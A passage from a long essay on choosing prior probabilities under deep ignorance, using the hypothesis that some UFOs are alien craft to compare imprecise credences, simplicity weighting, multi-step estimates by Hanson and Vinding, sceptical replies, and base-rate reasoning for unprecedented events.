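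Benétreau-Dupin gives up one demand, that the whole state should stay the same when every claim is swapped with its negation. The swap turns credences of 90%, 5% and 5% into 10%, 95% and 95%, which add up to 200% instead of 100%. Norton has a more basic objection to treating ignorance as holding all possible beliefs at once, because he thinks it is "the maintaining of none of them". Benétreau-Dupin answers that a committee holds only the beliefs all its members share, and in deep ignorance they share very few.

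### Walley's model

The statistician Peter Walley built a model that starts close to ignorance and can still learn. For a yes-or-no outcome, it uses the Beta priors, with a imagined successes and b imagined failures. Walley fixes their total, a + b, at a number s and includes every way of dividing it. Since s already has this meaning, let k be the number of real successes in n trials. A member who counts a share t of the imagined trials as successes has this credence in success on the next trial:

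(k + st) / (n + s)

As t runs from 0 to 1, the credence runs from k/(n+s) to (k+s)/(n+s), though no member quite reaches either end.

| Trials so far | Interval with s = 1 | Interval with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 failure | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 10 failures | 0 to 1/11 | 0 to 1/6 |
| 100 failures | 0 to 1/101 | 0 to 1/51 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 5/11 to 6/11 | 5/12 to 7/12 |

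Walley advised choosing s, the sum of each prior's parameters, between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). With two outcomes, the sum is 1 for the Jeffreys prior and 2 for the uniform prior, so each belongs to a set of priors that Walley would accept.

The model handles the partition problem well. If ten sightings all turn out to be balloons, the probability that the next one is an alien craft ranges from 0 to 1/6, whether we list one other possible cause or thirty. A longer list doesn't change the range for any one cause because the model's priors already include every way of dividing the two imagined trials among the causes. Under the rule of succession for several kinds of outcome, each cause added to the list lowers the probability of aliens.

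It works less well for events that have never happened. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns equipment faults with a shared cause, concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when a count is zero. Ten trials without a fault multiply every member's credence in a fault by 2/12, so an engineer who expected one fault in 1,000 trials would now expect one in 6,000. But ten trials without a fault are almost certain at either rate, so they should hardly change the estimate.

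The lower limit also stays at 0 until the first success. After many failures and no successes, the upper limit is close to s/n, so doubling s nearly doubles it.

### Why the full interval never narrows

A person who wants to assume nothing might drop the limit on s and admit every prior. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) reports Walley's proof that, under two principles he thought should apply to ignorance, every event that is neither certain nor impossible must have a probability interval from 0 to 1. But that interval stays at 0 to 1 whatever the evidence.

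Suppose new evidence favors "no UFOs are alien craft" over "some are" by 1,000 to 1. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, every member divides their odds on "some are" by 1,000. If the members' odds covered all positive numbers before, they still do. For example, the member who started at 9,000 to 1 is now at 9 to 1, a 90% probability.

The same thing happens with an unknown rate. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude it is nearly fair, but a committee member who started with 4,009 imagined heads and one imagined tail still gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, and other members end up at every other value between 0 and 1. Vallinder proves that a narrower starting interval doesn't solve this. If the committee admits every prior that puts the chance of heads on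 the first toss between, say, 10% and 90%, its credences still cover that whole interval after any number of tosses, because some members start with enough imagined tosses to outweigh the real ones. Walley's model avoids this by fixing the number of imagined trials.

Joyce accepts the result. Vallinder quotes him as saying "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how the data should change your beliefs. Walley also thought the full interval was a trivial model of a trivial state of belief, and he recommended priors close to it for practical work. But the philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a 0-to-1 interval is never a legitimate state of belief.

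Vallinder replies that pronounced ignorance isn't rare on Joyce's view. If a committee must include every credence function that the evidence allows, then before any evidence it must give the full interval to nearly every contingent claim, and most of those beliefs could never improve. This seems the most serious problem for imprecise credence. Fixing s at 2 solves it, but the evidence doesn't require that value, and Joyce objected to single priors because they go beyond the evidence.

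### White's coin

White describes a puzzle in which learning something makes an exact credence vague. Let q be "some UFOs are alien craft", and suppose a friend knows whether q is true. The friend takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "q" and "not q" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and paints over the original markings. The coin lands with "q" showing. How confident should we be that it landed heads?

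1. Before the toss, every member of the committee has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Their credences in q differ, so let x be one member's credence.
2. "q" can show in two ways. Either q is true and the coin lands heads, with probability x/2, or q is false and the coin lands tails, with probability (1 − x)/2.
3. These add up to 1/2. The member's new credence in heads is therefore x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x.
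4. If the members' values of x cover everything from 0 to 1, so do their new credences in heads.

If "not q" shows, the new credence is 1 − x, and the range is again 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation. White finds it absurd, because the side that shows seems to give us no evidence about whether a fair coin landed heads. He concludes that we should have started with a credence of one half in q. Another argument uses the Reflection Principle, which says that our present credences should match the ones we expect to have in the future. Before the toss, we know that our credence in heads will become the full interval, whichever side shows. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so Joyce's followers must either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept precise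 credences in White's case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects several replies. The side that shows changes a member's credence in heads unless that member has x = 1/2, as in Titelbaum and Hart's example of a coin that matches an improbable claim. Members who disagree about q should therefore disagree about the coin. Each member also satisfies the Reflection Principle, since x and 1 − x average to 1/2. Although the range for heads is the same whichever side shows, the two resulting committees differ because their members have learned different things.

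Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, answers by imagining many rounds, each with a new unknown claim. Before the coin lands, the only relevant group is all tosses, half of which are heads. After it lands, the toss also belongs to the group in which the "q" side shows. In that group, the share of heads equals the share of true claims, which we don't know. On this account, dilation is the right response because the two groups may have different frequencies of heads.

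Lingamneni also argues that someone who follows White would lose money to a better-informed opponent, because they will buy or sell bets on heads at 50 cents on the dollar after seeing the coin. If the claims concern French history and the opponent gets 70% of them right, the opponent can choose which side of each bet to take and make money over time. Someone who suspends judgment won't make those bets.

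White's supporters answer that such a person will also turn down bets on heads at 33 cents, which would be very profitable in the long run. Lingamneni replies that whether to buy depends on how the seller makes the offers. If the seller offers the bet on every toss, half of the bets will win, so the person should buy. If the seller can see the coin before deciding whether to offer the bet, the price may be a trap. This explains dilation well for a long series of claims, but it helps less with the UFO hypothesis, which isn't part of such a series.

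### Choosing with an interval

Intervals can make sense of choices that no single probability can. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red. Both choices make sense if a person judges each bet by the lowest probability it could have, which is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Some later experiments found this pattern of choices less common than people had thought.

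That cautious rule can leave a decision unsettled. Suppose ten sightings have turned out to be ordinary, and a $10 ticket pays $1,000 if the next one is an alien craft. With s = 2, the expected profit ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of about $157. Someone who goes by the lowest figure refuses the ticket, someone who goes by the highest buys it, and someone who acts only when every prior gives the same advice has no answer.

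Elga's objection uses two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, but a person with the full interval may refuse both, because each could lose. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with imprecise credences forbids refusing both, so credences should be exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Others think that refusing both bets is permissible. Neither answer shows that the person's credences were wrong, but a theory of belief is less useful if we can't use it to decide which bets to take.

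Forecasts that use imprecise probabilities are also difficult to score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if people expect their best score only when they report what they really believe. Squared error is strictly proper for single probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities to argue that Joyce can't combine imprecise credence with his view that accuracy is what makes credences rational.

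### Two urns and a sphere

Defenders of the principle of indifference also object that wide intervals ignore the number of possibilities. Suppose every ball in one urn is black or white, while each ball in another may be any of ten colours, including black. We know nothing else about either urn. If drawing a black ball wins a million dollars, it seems clear that we should draw from the first urn. The principle supports this choice because it gives black a probability of 1/2 in the first urn and 1/10 in the second. A wide interval puts the probability of black between 0 and 1 for both urns, so it provides no reason to choose the first.

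Walley's model gives the same interval for both urns before any draws, because the interval doesn't change when we add entries to a list. That is also why the model worked so well for the list of balloons and other causes. Anyone who wants to keep the preference for the first urn has to add it as a condition on the committee, for example that every member must think black likelier in that urn. It's hard to know how much of the preference comes from experience of people who fill urns, who rarely mention ten colours and then use only black. The argument from the urns applies only where there is a single correct list of finitely many possibilities, which the UFO hypothesis lacks.

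Some philosophers argue for imprecise probabilities on grounds that don't depend on scarce evidence. If a point is chosen at random from the surface of a sphere, we might assume that rotating a region never changes its probability. Mathematicians have shown that some regions are so intricately scattered that no probability can be assigned to them consistently with this assumption. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022) argued from such cases that some chances are imprecise and that imprecise credences can be rational.

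*Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (*Mind*, 2025) replies that their argument relies on other assumptions about probability that already conflict with the symmetry. It recommends rejecting the symmetry, partly because the symmetry has implausible consequences for decisions. Under a weaker principle, turning the sphere never changes which of two regions is more probable. This principle supports a better argument for imprecision, but the paper shows that it conflicts with ordinary judgments about what is probable. The paper concludes that we have reason to distrust both principles for regions without a measurable area. Joyce's case is unaffected because it rests on how little we know about ordinary things like coins.

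### Filling in the box

Surveys and forecasting sites usually require a single percentage, even from people who think no single number is right. Answering 50% because it is halfway between 0 and 1 brings back the principle of indifference. Reporting the midpoint of Walley's interval causes a similar problem. With s = 2, the midpoint is always (k+1)/(n+2), which is the estimate Laplace's rule of succession gives from a uniform prior.

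It is more useful to ask which probabilities we have reason to exclude. Suppose someone can rule out everything except probabilities from one in a billion, Sandberg's prior for alien UFOs, to one in 1,000. That range is often narrow enough to act on. A $1 ticket that pays $100 if the UFO hypothesis is true is worth at most 10 cents at any probability in the range, so they can refuse it without settling on a single number.

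If the box still requires a single number, the person has to choose one and should give the range beside it. The midpoint of that range is about 1 in 2,000 on the ordinary probability scale but 1 in a million on a logarithmic scale.

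## Priors built from the content of the claim

Anyone who puts the probability of the UFO hypothesis between one in a billion and one in 1,000 needs reasons for both ends of the range, and these can come from the claim itself. The claim requires intelligent beings to have arisen elsewhere, and their craft to have crossed interstellar space and caused some of our unexplained sightings. People who understand the claim already know a good deal that bears on its probability, even if they have never read a UFO report.

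### A question in unknown words

The economist Tyler Cowen had called the future of AI too uncertain to predict. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) with a question about which we know nothing, "are bloxors greeblic?", and gave "yes" a 50% probability. He adds that anyone who gives a different number must have a specific case for it and can't be relying on uncertainty alone.

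A decent argument for the 50% is that every statement has a negation, and exactly one of the two is true. If someone lists many statements along with their negations and picks one at random, it will be true half the time. A question in unknown words could come from either side of such a pair, because "greeblic" might mean "not frimp".

But understanding even a little of a claim can change the probability we should give it. Suppose the next question is whether bloxors are greeblic and snarpish. We know what "and" means, so this claim can't be more probable than the claim that bloxors are greeblic. If we treat the two properties as unrelated and give each 1/2, the pair gets 1/4. Assigning 1/2 to "greeblic", to "greeblic and snarpish" and to "greeblic but not snarpish" breaks the laws of probability, because the last two must add up to the first.

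In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person asked another whether all "fnynznaqre"s are "nzcuvovna"s. The other settled on about 25%, after allowing for a human having chosen the question. The words are "salamander" and "amphibian" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet, so the correct answer is yes. An estimate of 25% was sensible only for someone who couldn't read the scrambled words.

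A reader commenting on the post *On Having No Clue* compares bloxors with a coin toss. You would think a friend was out of their mind if they claimed to know how a fair coin will land, but you would believe them if they claimed to know that bloxors are greeblic. The UFO hypothesis differs from both, because we already understand the words and a dictionary wouldn't help.

### Weighting by simplicity

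One way to turn content into a number is to favor simple hypotheses. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed writing each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations, and giving a program of n bits a weight of

2^(−n)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this rule, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

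This gives some protection against the partition problem. Another comment under *On Having No Clue* points out that if we split a hypothesis A into A1 and A2, each part usually adds some further property to A. Each part is therefore more complex than A and should start with a lower probability, so the split doesn't have to lower the probability of A's rivals.

Alexander gives a good example of what goes wrong without such a rule. Astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and someone lists a hundred ways the encounter could end, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone. It doesn't follow that the chance of this is 1%, and Alexander objects that the outcomes aren't equally specific. The list might include aliens who want to study us and aliens whose religion makes them give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. Simplicity weighting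 would lower the prior of the cookie story for each of its details.

However, the weights apply to complete descriptions of what happens, not to sentences. "Some UFOs are alien craft" and "no UFOs are alien craft" are about equally long, so weighting the sentences by length would bring us back to about one half. To find the credence, we would have to take all the programs that fit what we know and calculate what share of their total weight belongs to those in which some UFOs are alien craft. Nobody can do this, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output.

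The idea still helps separate claims that need new laws of nature from claims that don't. Robin Hanson's *Aliens Are Not Crazy Unlikely* contrasts alien visitors with telepathy and ghosts, which would violate well-established theories. Lane's *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar contrast to argue against the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Lane argues that goblins in the attic deserve an extremely low prior because they conflict with what we know about reality, but that an alien spaceship could arrive tomorrow without overturning any scientific theory.

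That alien visits would break no law of nature is a fair reason to give them a higher prior than goblins, but it doesn't set a minimum for that prior. Winning next week's lottery breaks no law of nature either, and the chance for one ticket may be one in many millions.

Simplicity is also hard to judge intuitively. Lane proposes that aliens would secretly gather information about inhabited planets and destroy rivals before they became dangerous. He considers this simpler than the idea that complex life is rare, because rarity might need many separate explanations. A sceptic can answer that it is simpler still to suppose no aliens have come here.

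When a claim's prior depends on the length of its description, small differences in length change the probability a great deal. A probability of one in 10,000 corresponds to a description of about 13 bits, and one in a billion to about 30. The difference of 17 bits is roughly two typed characters, and changing the programming language can lengthen or shorten a description by far more than that.

### Any coherent prior

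Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed subjective Bayesianism in the 1920s and 1930s. In its pure form, it allows any prior that is coherent, meaning that a person's credences obey the laws of probability. Subjective Bayesians don't look for a formula to choose among these priors.

Incoherent credences can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives "some UFOs are alien craft" 50% and "no UFOs are alien craft" 60% should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first is true, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second is true. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.10 to get back $1. Lowering the second credence to 50% removes the certain loss, but so does lowering the first to 40%, or choosing any other pair that adds up to 100%, such as one in a billion and the remainder.

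Strong enough evidence can lead people with very different priors to the same conclusion. If two people accept the same Bayes factor, it multiplies both their odds, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 has about 100,000 times the odds of someone who starts at one in a billion. After evidence with a combined factor of ten billion, the first person has odds of about a million to one in favor of the claim and the second has about 10 to 1, so both think it is probably true. Evidence with a factor of 10 leaves them at about one in 1,000 and one in 100 million.

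On this view, a prior of 50% for the UFO hypothesis isn't irrational in itself, but it has to fit with the person's other credences. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that any civilisation could have reached Earth by now can't consistently give 50% to the claim that one is flying in our skies. To find out what their other beliefs imply about the claim, they have to break it into steps.

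### Hanson's four steps

The chance that four things are all true is a product:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the steps need not be independent. Hanson's prior is a product of such factors. His steps start in the cluster of young stars where the Sun formed and involve panspermia, the idea that rocks can carry life from one world to another.

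1. Life arrived in that cluster from elsewhere and spread among its stars, including ours.
2. One of the other stars produced an advanced, long-lived civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation stopped itself from expanding, wanted its siblings to do the same, and travelled here long ago to wait for us.
4. While it waits, it causes or permits the kind of encounters that people report as UFOs.

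Hanson gives each of the four steps a chance of at least 10%, given the steps before it, so the chance that all four hold is at least one in 10,000. He later put the prior between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

The story looks contrived, but each part explains something. The shared origin explains how we could have neighbours in a universe that otherwise looks empty. The rule against expansion explains why the aliens haven't taken over the galaxy, and enforcing it gives them a reason to come here. In *Explaining All The Weird UFO Aliens*, Hanson suggests that they hope to domesticate us by looking impressive and peaceful until we defer to them and follow their rule.

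He thinks a full analysis needs more than the one-in-10,000 figure. It would compare four explanations of the puzzling cases (error, hoax, secret human organisations and aliens), using a prior and a likelihood for each.

Hanson's earlier comparison with attempted murder used prior odds below one in a trillion. His later comparison uses an ordinary murder trial. About one death in 1,000 is a murder, he says, and a victim has about 1,000 associates who might have done it. The prior that a particular associate murdered the person who died is then one in a million, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than his prior for alien UFOs. Yet courts convict people on testimony that he considers not much better than the evidence in the top dozen UFO cases.

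The comparison leaves out the physical evidence available at the start of a murder trial. If the victim has a bullet in the chest, that evidence has overcome the prior of one in 1,000 for "this death was a murder" before any witness speaks. The witnesses only have to help establish which of the associates did it, and the police may also have a gun that matches the bullet. The UFO witness has to establish that there was a visitor at all, with no physical evidence comparable to the body. So the low prior for murder doesn't show that UFO testimony can overcome a prior of one in 10,000.

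### One motive among very many

The fourth step drew the most complaints. Critics asked why aliens who can cross interstellar space would be evasive without either hiding completely or announcing themselves. Hanson replied that human societies often do things that seem to defeat their own purposes, so we shouldn't be sure how a completely alien one would behave in detail. He thought 10% was reasonable.

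One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. The reader wrote that "we have no idea" suggests a probability near 50% for a bare yes-or-no claim, but a tiny one for a single possibility among a huge number of possible motives. If visiting aliens might want any of 10,000 comparable things, and only one of them leads to half-hidden flights over navy ships, the fourth factor is one in 10,000 and the whole prior falls to one in ten million.

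This is a good objection to any particular story about why they behave this way. But the fourth step is about their behavior, which several motives could produce: studying our reactions, getting us used to company, carelessness, or something we can't imagine. The factor for this step is the share of all plausible motives that would lead to sightings like ours. Hanson must think this share is at least a tenth, while his reader thinks it is tiny.

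Being unsure of the share doesn't by itself make it small. If someone can't say whether the share is one in ten or one in a million, the log-uniform prior that gave about 7% for an unknown rate also gives about 7% here. That is close to Hanson's 10%, but it is just as sensitive to the limits they choose for the prior.

### Vinding's case against extreme confidence

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*, Vinding (2023) asks whether anything justifies more than 99.99% confidence that there are no advanced aliens on or around Earth. Vinding examines three possible grounds for such confidence.

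The first is an extremely low prior, because the sky looks empty and many steps toward intelligent life seem to have happened only once on Earth. Vinding answers that life in our galaxy might share an origin, in which case empty galaxies elsewhere say little about our neighbours. Advanced civilisations might also be hard to see from far away, and light from distant galaxies shows them as they were long ago. A step may have happened only once on Earth because the first species to take it left no room for another. And by a rough extrapolation there are some 20 trillion habitable planets within 300 million light years. (That last number settles little, since the chance per planet could be far below one in 20 trillion.)

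The second ground is that the technology is impossible. Vinding doubts that we can put the probability much below 50% that a civilisation thousands or millions of years ahead of us could develop it.

The third ground is that we would have noticed alien visitors. Vinding thinks aliens' most plausible reason for coming is to learn how life and civilisations develop, since this would help them predict others they might meet later. Researchers who want to observe natural behaviour try not to disturb it, so these visitors would probably keep a low profile and perhaps run an occasional experiment.

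Vinding then puts numbers on all this. There is a 10% chance that at least one civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that it is here if so, which makes a prior of 1%. If aliens are here, the chance that they leave no trace is 10%, that they are occasionally visible 30%, and that they are obvious 60%. If they aren't here, there is a 98% chance of seeing nothing truly unusual. For a world with no truly unusual sightings, Bayes' rule gives

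0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

This calculation gives the figure of 1 in 1,000. The only aliens it allows for are ones who leave no trace, so none of that probability counts toward the UFO hypothesis.

The second calculation assumes that people do occasionally see truly unusual UFOs. Vinding gives this a probability of about 1.5% without aliens, so the result is

0.01 × 0.30 / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 17%

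Vinding thinks our evidence looks more like this second case, citing the 2004 Nimitz incident, in which US Navy pilots and a radar operator reported an object with extraordinary abilities. The jump from 1% to 17% depends heavily on the 1.5%. If errors, glitches and secret aircraft had a 30% chance of producing such reports instead, the reports would be no more likely with aliens than without them, and the estimate would stay at 1%.

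Vinding says the numbers are rough and accepts that priors a few orders of magnitude lower are defensible. The main claim is that even one in 10,000 is too high to ignore when the consequences would be so large. That seems right as a point about decisions, and most disputes over the individual figures don't affect it. The claim doesn't rule out Sandberg's one in a billion, which comes from a much lower estimate of how often intelligent life arises.

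### The sceptics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, rejects the idea that UFOs are alien craft, mainly because of how the aliens are supposed to behave. The blog post *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023) reproduces his argument, on which he has also bet money. He says known physics allows surveillance robots about the size of bacteria, so visitors wouldn't need large, visible craft. He also argues that anything that crosses interstellar space should be far more intelligent than we are. If such beings wanted to hide, we would never see them; if they wanted to help openly, people wouldn't be dying of cancer; and if they wanted neither, they would have harvested the solar system for matter and energy.

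Yudkowsky admits to enormous uncertainty about alien minds, but he thinks that nearly all the minds he can't choose between wouldn't come here quietly and then fly around in giant vehicles. So, he concludes, "you can approximately leave that possibility out of your thinking." This is a better argument than pointing to a long list of motives, because it doesn't require the motives to be equally likely, only that very few of them lead to what people report.

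His three cases leave out half-hidden aliens, who usually hide but accept being seen when they have a reason. A defender can add that our existence already rules out aliens who harvest solar systems, so the quieter kinds make up a larger share of what remains. This is true, but it helps less than it seems to, because the same evidence makes it less likely that any aliens are near. Suppose the prior for aliens near Earth is 1%, and of those aliens 90% would have harvested everything, 9% would hide perfectly and 1% would be half-hidden. Once we know that the solar system is intact, the half-hidden share rises from 1% to 10%, but the probability that any aliens are near drops from 1% to about 0.1%. The probability of half-hidden aliens near Earth is therefore still about 0.01%.

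A sceptical post on LessWrong instead grants a high prior, because the universe is old and has an enormous number of stars, and our own descendants might well send craft to other planets. The post uses 50% for illustration. If several pilots are nine times as likely to report the same strange object when alien craft exist as when they don't, the probability rises to 90%. The author accepts this arithmetic but still thinks alien craft are very unlikely, because the calculation leaves out everything we haven't seen.

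The post compares UFOs to Bigfoot, the ape said to live in North American forests. People took grainy footage of it more seriously in the 1960s, when few hikers carried cameras. Now almost all hikers do, and nobody has a clear close-up. Similarly, no alien craft has flown beside a passenger jet in view of hundreds of people, and no local government has captured one and posted the photographs. If decades of alien flights would have had a 99% chance of producing evidence this clear, its absence divides the odds by about 100, which lowers the 90% probability to 8%.

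Hanson says that camera phones haven't changed the quality of the best UFO cases. But a comment under *Explaining All The Weird UFO Aliens* gives an ordinary reason why unexplained sightings are blurry: people can usually identify an object they see clearly, so only the unclear sightings remain unexplained.

There is a risk of counting this objection twice. In his fourth step, Hanson already assumes that the aliens are evasive without hiding completely, and he multiplies the prior by one tenth for it. A hypothesis that includes this behavior predicts blurry evidence, so the blur can't lower its probability again. If the hypothesis leaves the behavior out, its prior doesn't need this factor, but getting only blurry evidence is then unlikely under it. Either way, the behavior should lower the probability only once. The dispute is over whether the factor should be a tenth, as Hanson says, or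 something closer to Yudkowsky's "approximately" nothing.

### One update

Take Hanson's minimum of one in 10,000 as the prior, and suppose that a new batch of reports is ten times as likely if the UFO hypothesis is true. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the new odds are 10 to 9,999. The posterior is 10/10,009, or about one in 1,000. The same evidence has very different results for people who start elsewhere:

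| Prior | Evidence 2 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 10,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Starting from Hanson's minimum, reaching even odds takes evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Four independent reports would be enough if each were 10 times more likely under the hypothesis. But if four pilots saw the same glare, or four sensors had the same fault, their reports are not independent, and their combined weight is closer to that of one report than of four.

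### Counting steps

If someone knew every conditional probability, it wouldn't matter how they divided a claim into steps. Splitting a step with a 10% chance into two might give 25% and 40%, whose product is still 10%. People who guess tend not to adjust like this. If they assign 10% to every step that seems "unlikely but possible", two steps give 1%, four give one in 10,000 and six give one in a million. Vinding's prior uses two steps and Hanson's minimum uses four. The two priors also describe different claims, but multiplying Vinding's 1% by the 30% for occasional visibility still gives 0.3%, which is 30 times Hanson's minimum.

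The number of steps is therefore another choice of partition. A sceptic can add steps for surviving the journey, keeping machines running for millions of years and maintaining a single policy all that time. A believer can object that each chain covers only one route, but the probability of the UFO hypothesis is the sum over all the routes. Hanson's chain requires a sibling star, for example, while Vinding also allows visitors from other galaxies. Hanson later widened "aliens" to include an ancient civilisation in our oceans, time travellers and visitors from other dimensions, though most of these added routes don't involve extraterrestrials.

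We can split familiar explanations more easily than strange ones because we know more about them. A commenter on *On Having No Clue* warns that someone could use this to lower the prior of any new idea, by splitting the familiar explanations into more possibilities. The post argues that there is no neutral way to choose a division. To justify one, we need reason to think its parts are equally likely, which is what we were trying to establish.

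Small errors also multiply. If each of Hanson's four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from one in 810,000 to one in 123. The errors might partly cancel, but a person who overestimates one factor often overestimates the others. One reader of Vinding's essay suggested replacing the 1% prior with an interval from one in a quadrillion to one in two.

Sandberg's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds a similar problem in estimates of how many civilisations exist. The paradox is that we see no aliens, even though a modest chance of life on each of a huge number of planets seems to guarantee some. People multiply several uncertain factors as if each were known, which makes them overconfident about the result. Suppose there are a million suitable planets, and the chance that each produces a civilisation is either one in 1,000 or one in a billion, with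 equal credence in both. The average chance is about one in 2,000, which suggests 500 civilisations and makes it look almost certain that there is at least one. But if the chance is one in a billion, there is almost certainly none, so the credence in at least one should be about 50%.

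## Base rates for events that have never happened

Multiplying several guesses together can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of thousands, so many forecasters start by counting past cases instead. They look for a group of cases that resemble the new one (the reference class) and calculate the share in which the outcome occurred (the base rate).

### Outside first

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Suppose you know a lot about the Renzetti family and have to guess whether they own a pet. A good forecaster first finds out what share of American households own a pet, about 62%, and then adjusts for what they know about the family. Tetlock and Gardner call the 62% the "outside view" and the details about the family the "inside view", terms they take from the psychologist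 Daniel Kahneman.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known such launch was in 2017. Only the second remark leads to a rough frequency. Karvetski and colleagues accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a crude reference class, but they expect the outside view to be more accurate in the long run.

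There is usually more than one class to choose from. In November 2021 a set of course notes, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), asked whether Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had lasted the full four years, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five presidents who had gone by that point gives 49 out of 53, or 92%. Death rates for a man of 78 suggest about 85%. These answers are close enough that the choice hardly matters. (Biden was still president on that date.)

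People also use these terms loosely. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, notes that people often say "base rate" when they mean "outside view", "reference class" or "prior probability". *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the term "outside view" because people now apply it to many kinds of reasoning besides comparison with a reference class. Someone who gives a 1% probability of alien visitors and calls it an outside view may not have counted any past cases.

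### When the count is zero

No government has ever confirmed alien visitors, but an apparent base rate of zero doesn't justify a credence of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and plenty of things happen for the first time. No US president had resigned before Richard Nixon, for example. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication missing from one series of patients can still occur in the next. Some surgeons were then reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

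One remedy is to widen the reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that some people argue every event is unique in some way, and that its uniqueness depends on how we define the reference class. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, suggests comparing nuclear wars with conventional wars, which probably escalate in similar ways. The comparison becomes less useful as the cases become less alike, but he prefers a poor comparison to none. For the UFO hypothesis, we could widen the class to all reports of things unknown to science, a few of which scientists later confirmed. A believer and a sceptic would disagree about how similar those cases are to UFOs.

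Another remedy is to count near misses. Spencer Graves proposes listing the incidents that might have led to nuclear war, modelling the time between them, and estimating the chance that a repeat of each would end in war. For a rare event, this amounts to

yearly chance of the event ≈ incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes the event

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 such incidents since 1945, a little under one a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a nuclear war, the yearly chance would be about 0.08%, or 0.8% if each had a 1 in 100 chance.

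Baum and colleagues didn't choose a figure, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American forces dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing.

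A critic told Graves that putting numbers on such things was rank speculation. Graves replied that refusing to speculate has the same effect on behaviour as calling the probability negligible. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the speculation more precise. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and that the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

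Near misses are even harder to identify for UFOs. For a question about official confirmation, we might count announcements like the 2025 one about a rock on Mars. For the UFO hypothesis itself, an unexplained video is a near miss only if the object in it might really have been alien.

### Empty years as failed trials

We can also treat the time without the event as a run of failures. After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(n+2) chance of success. The course notes apply it to someone who was late for their first two meetings and so has a 25% chance of being on time for the third.

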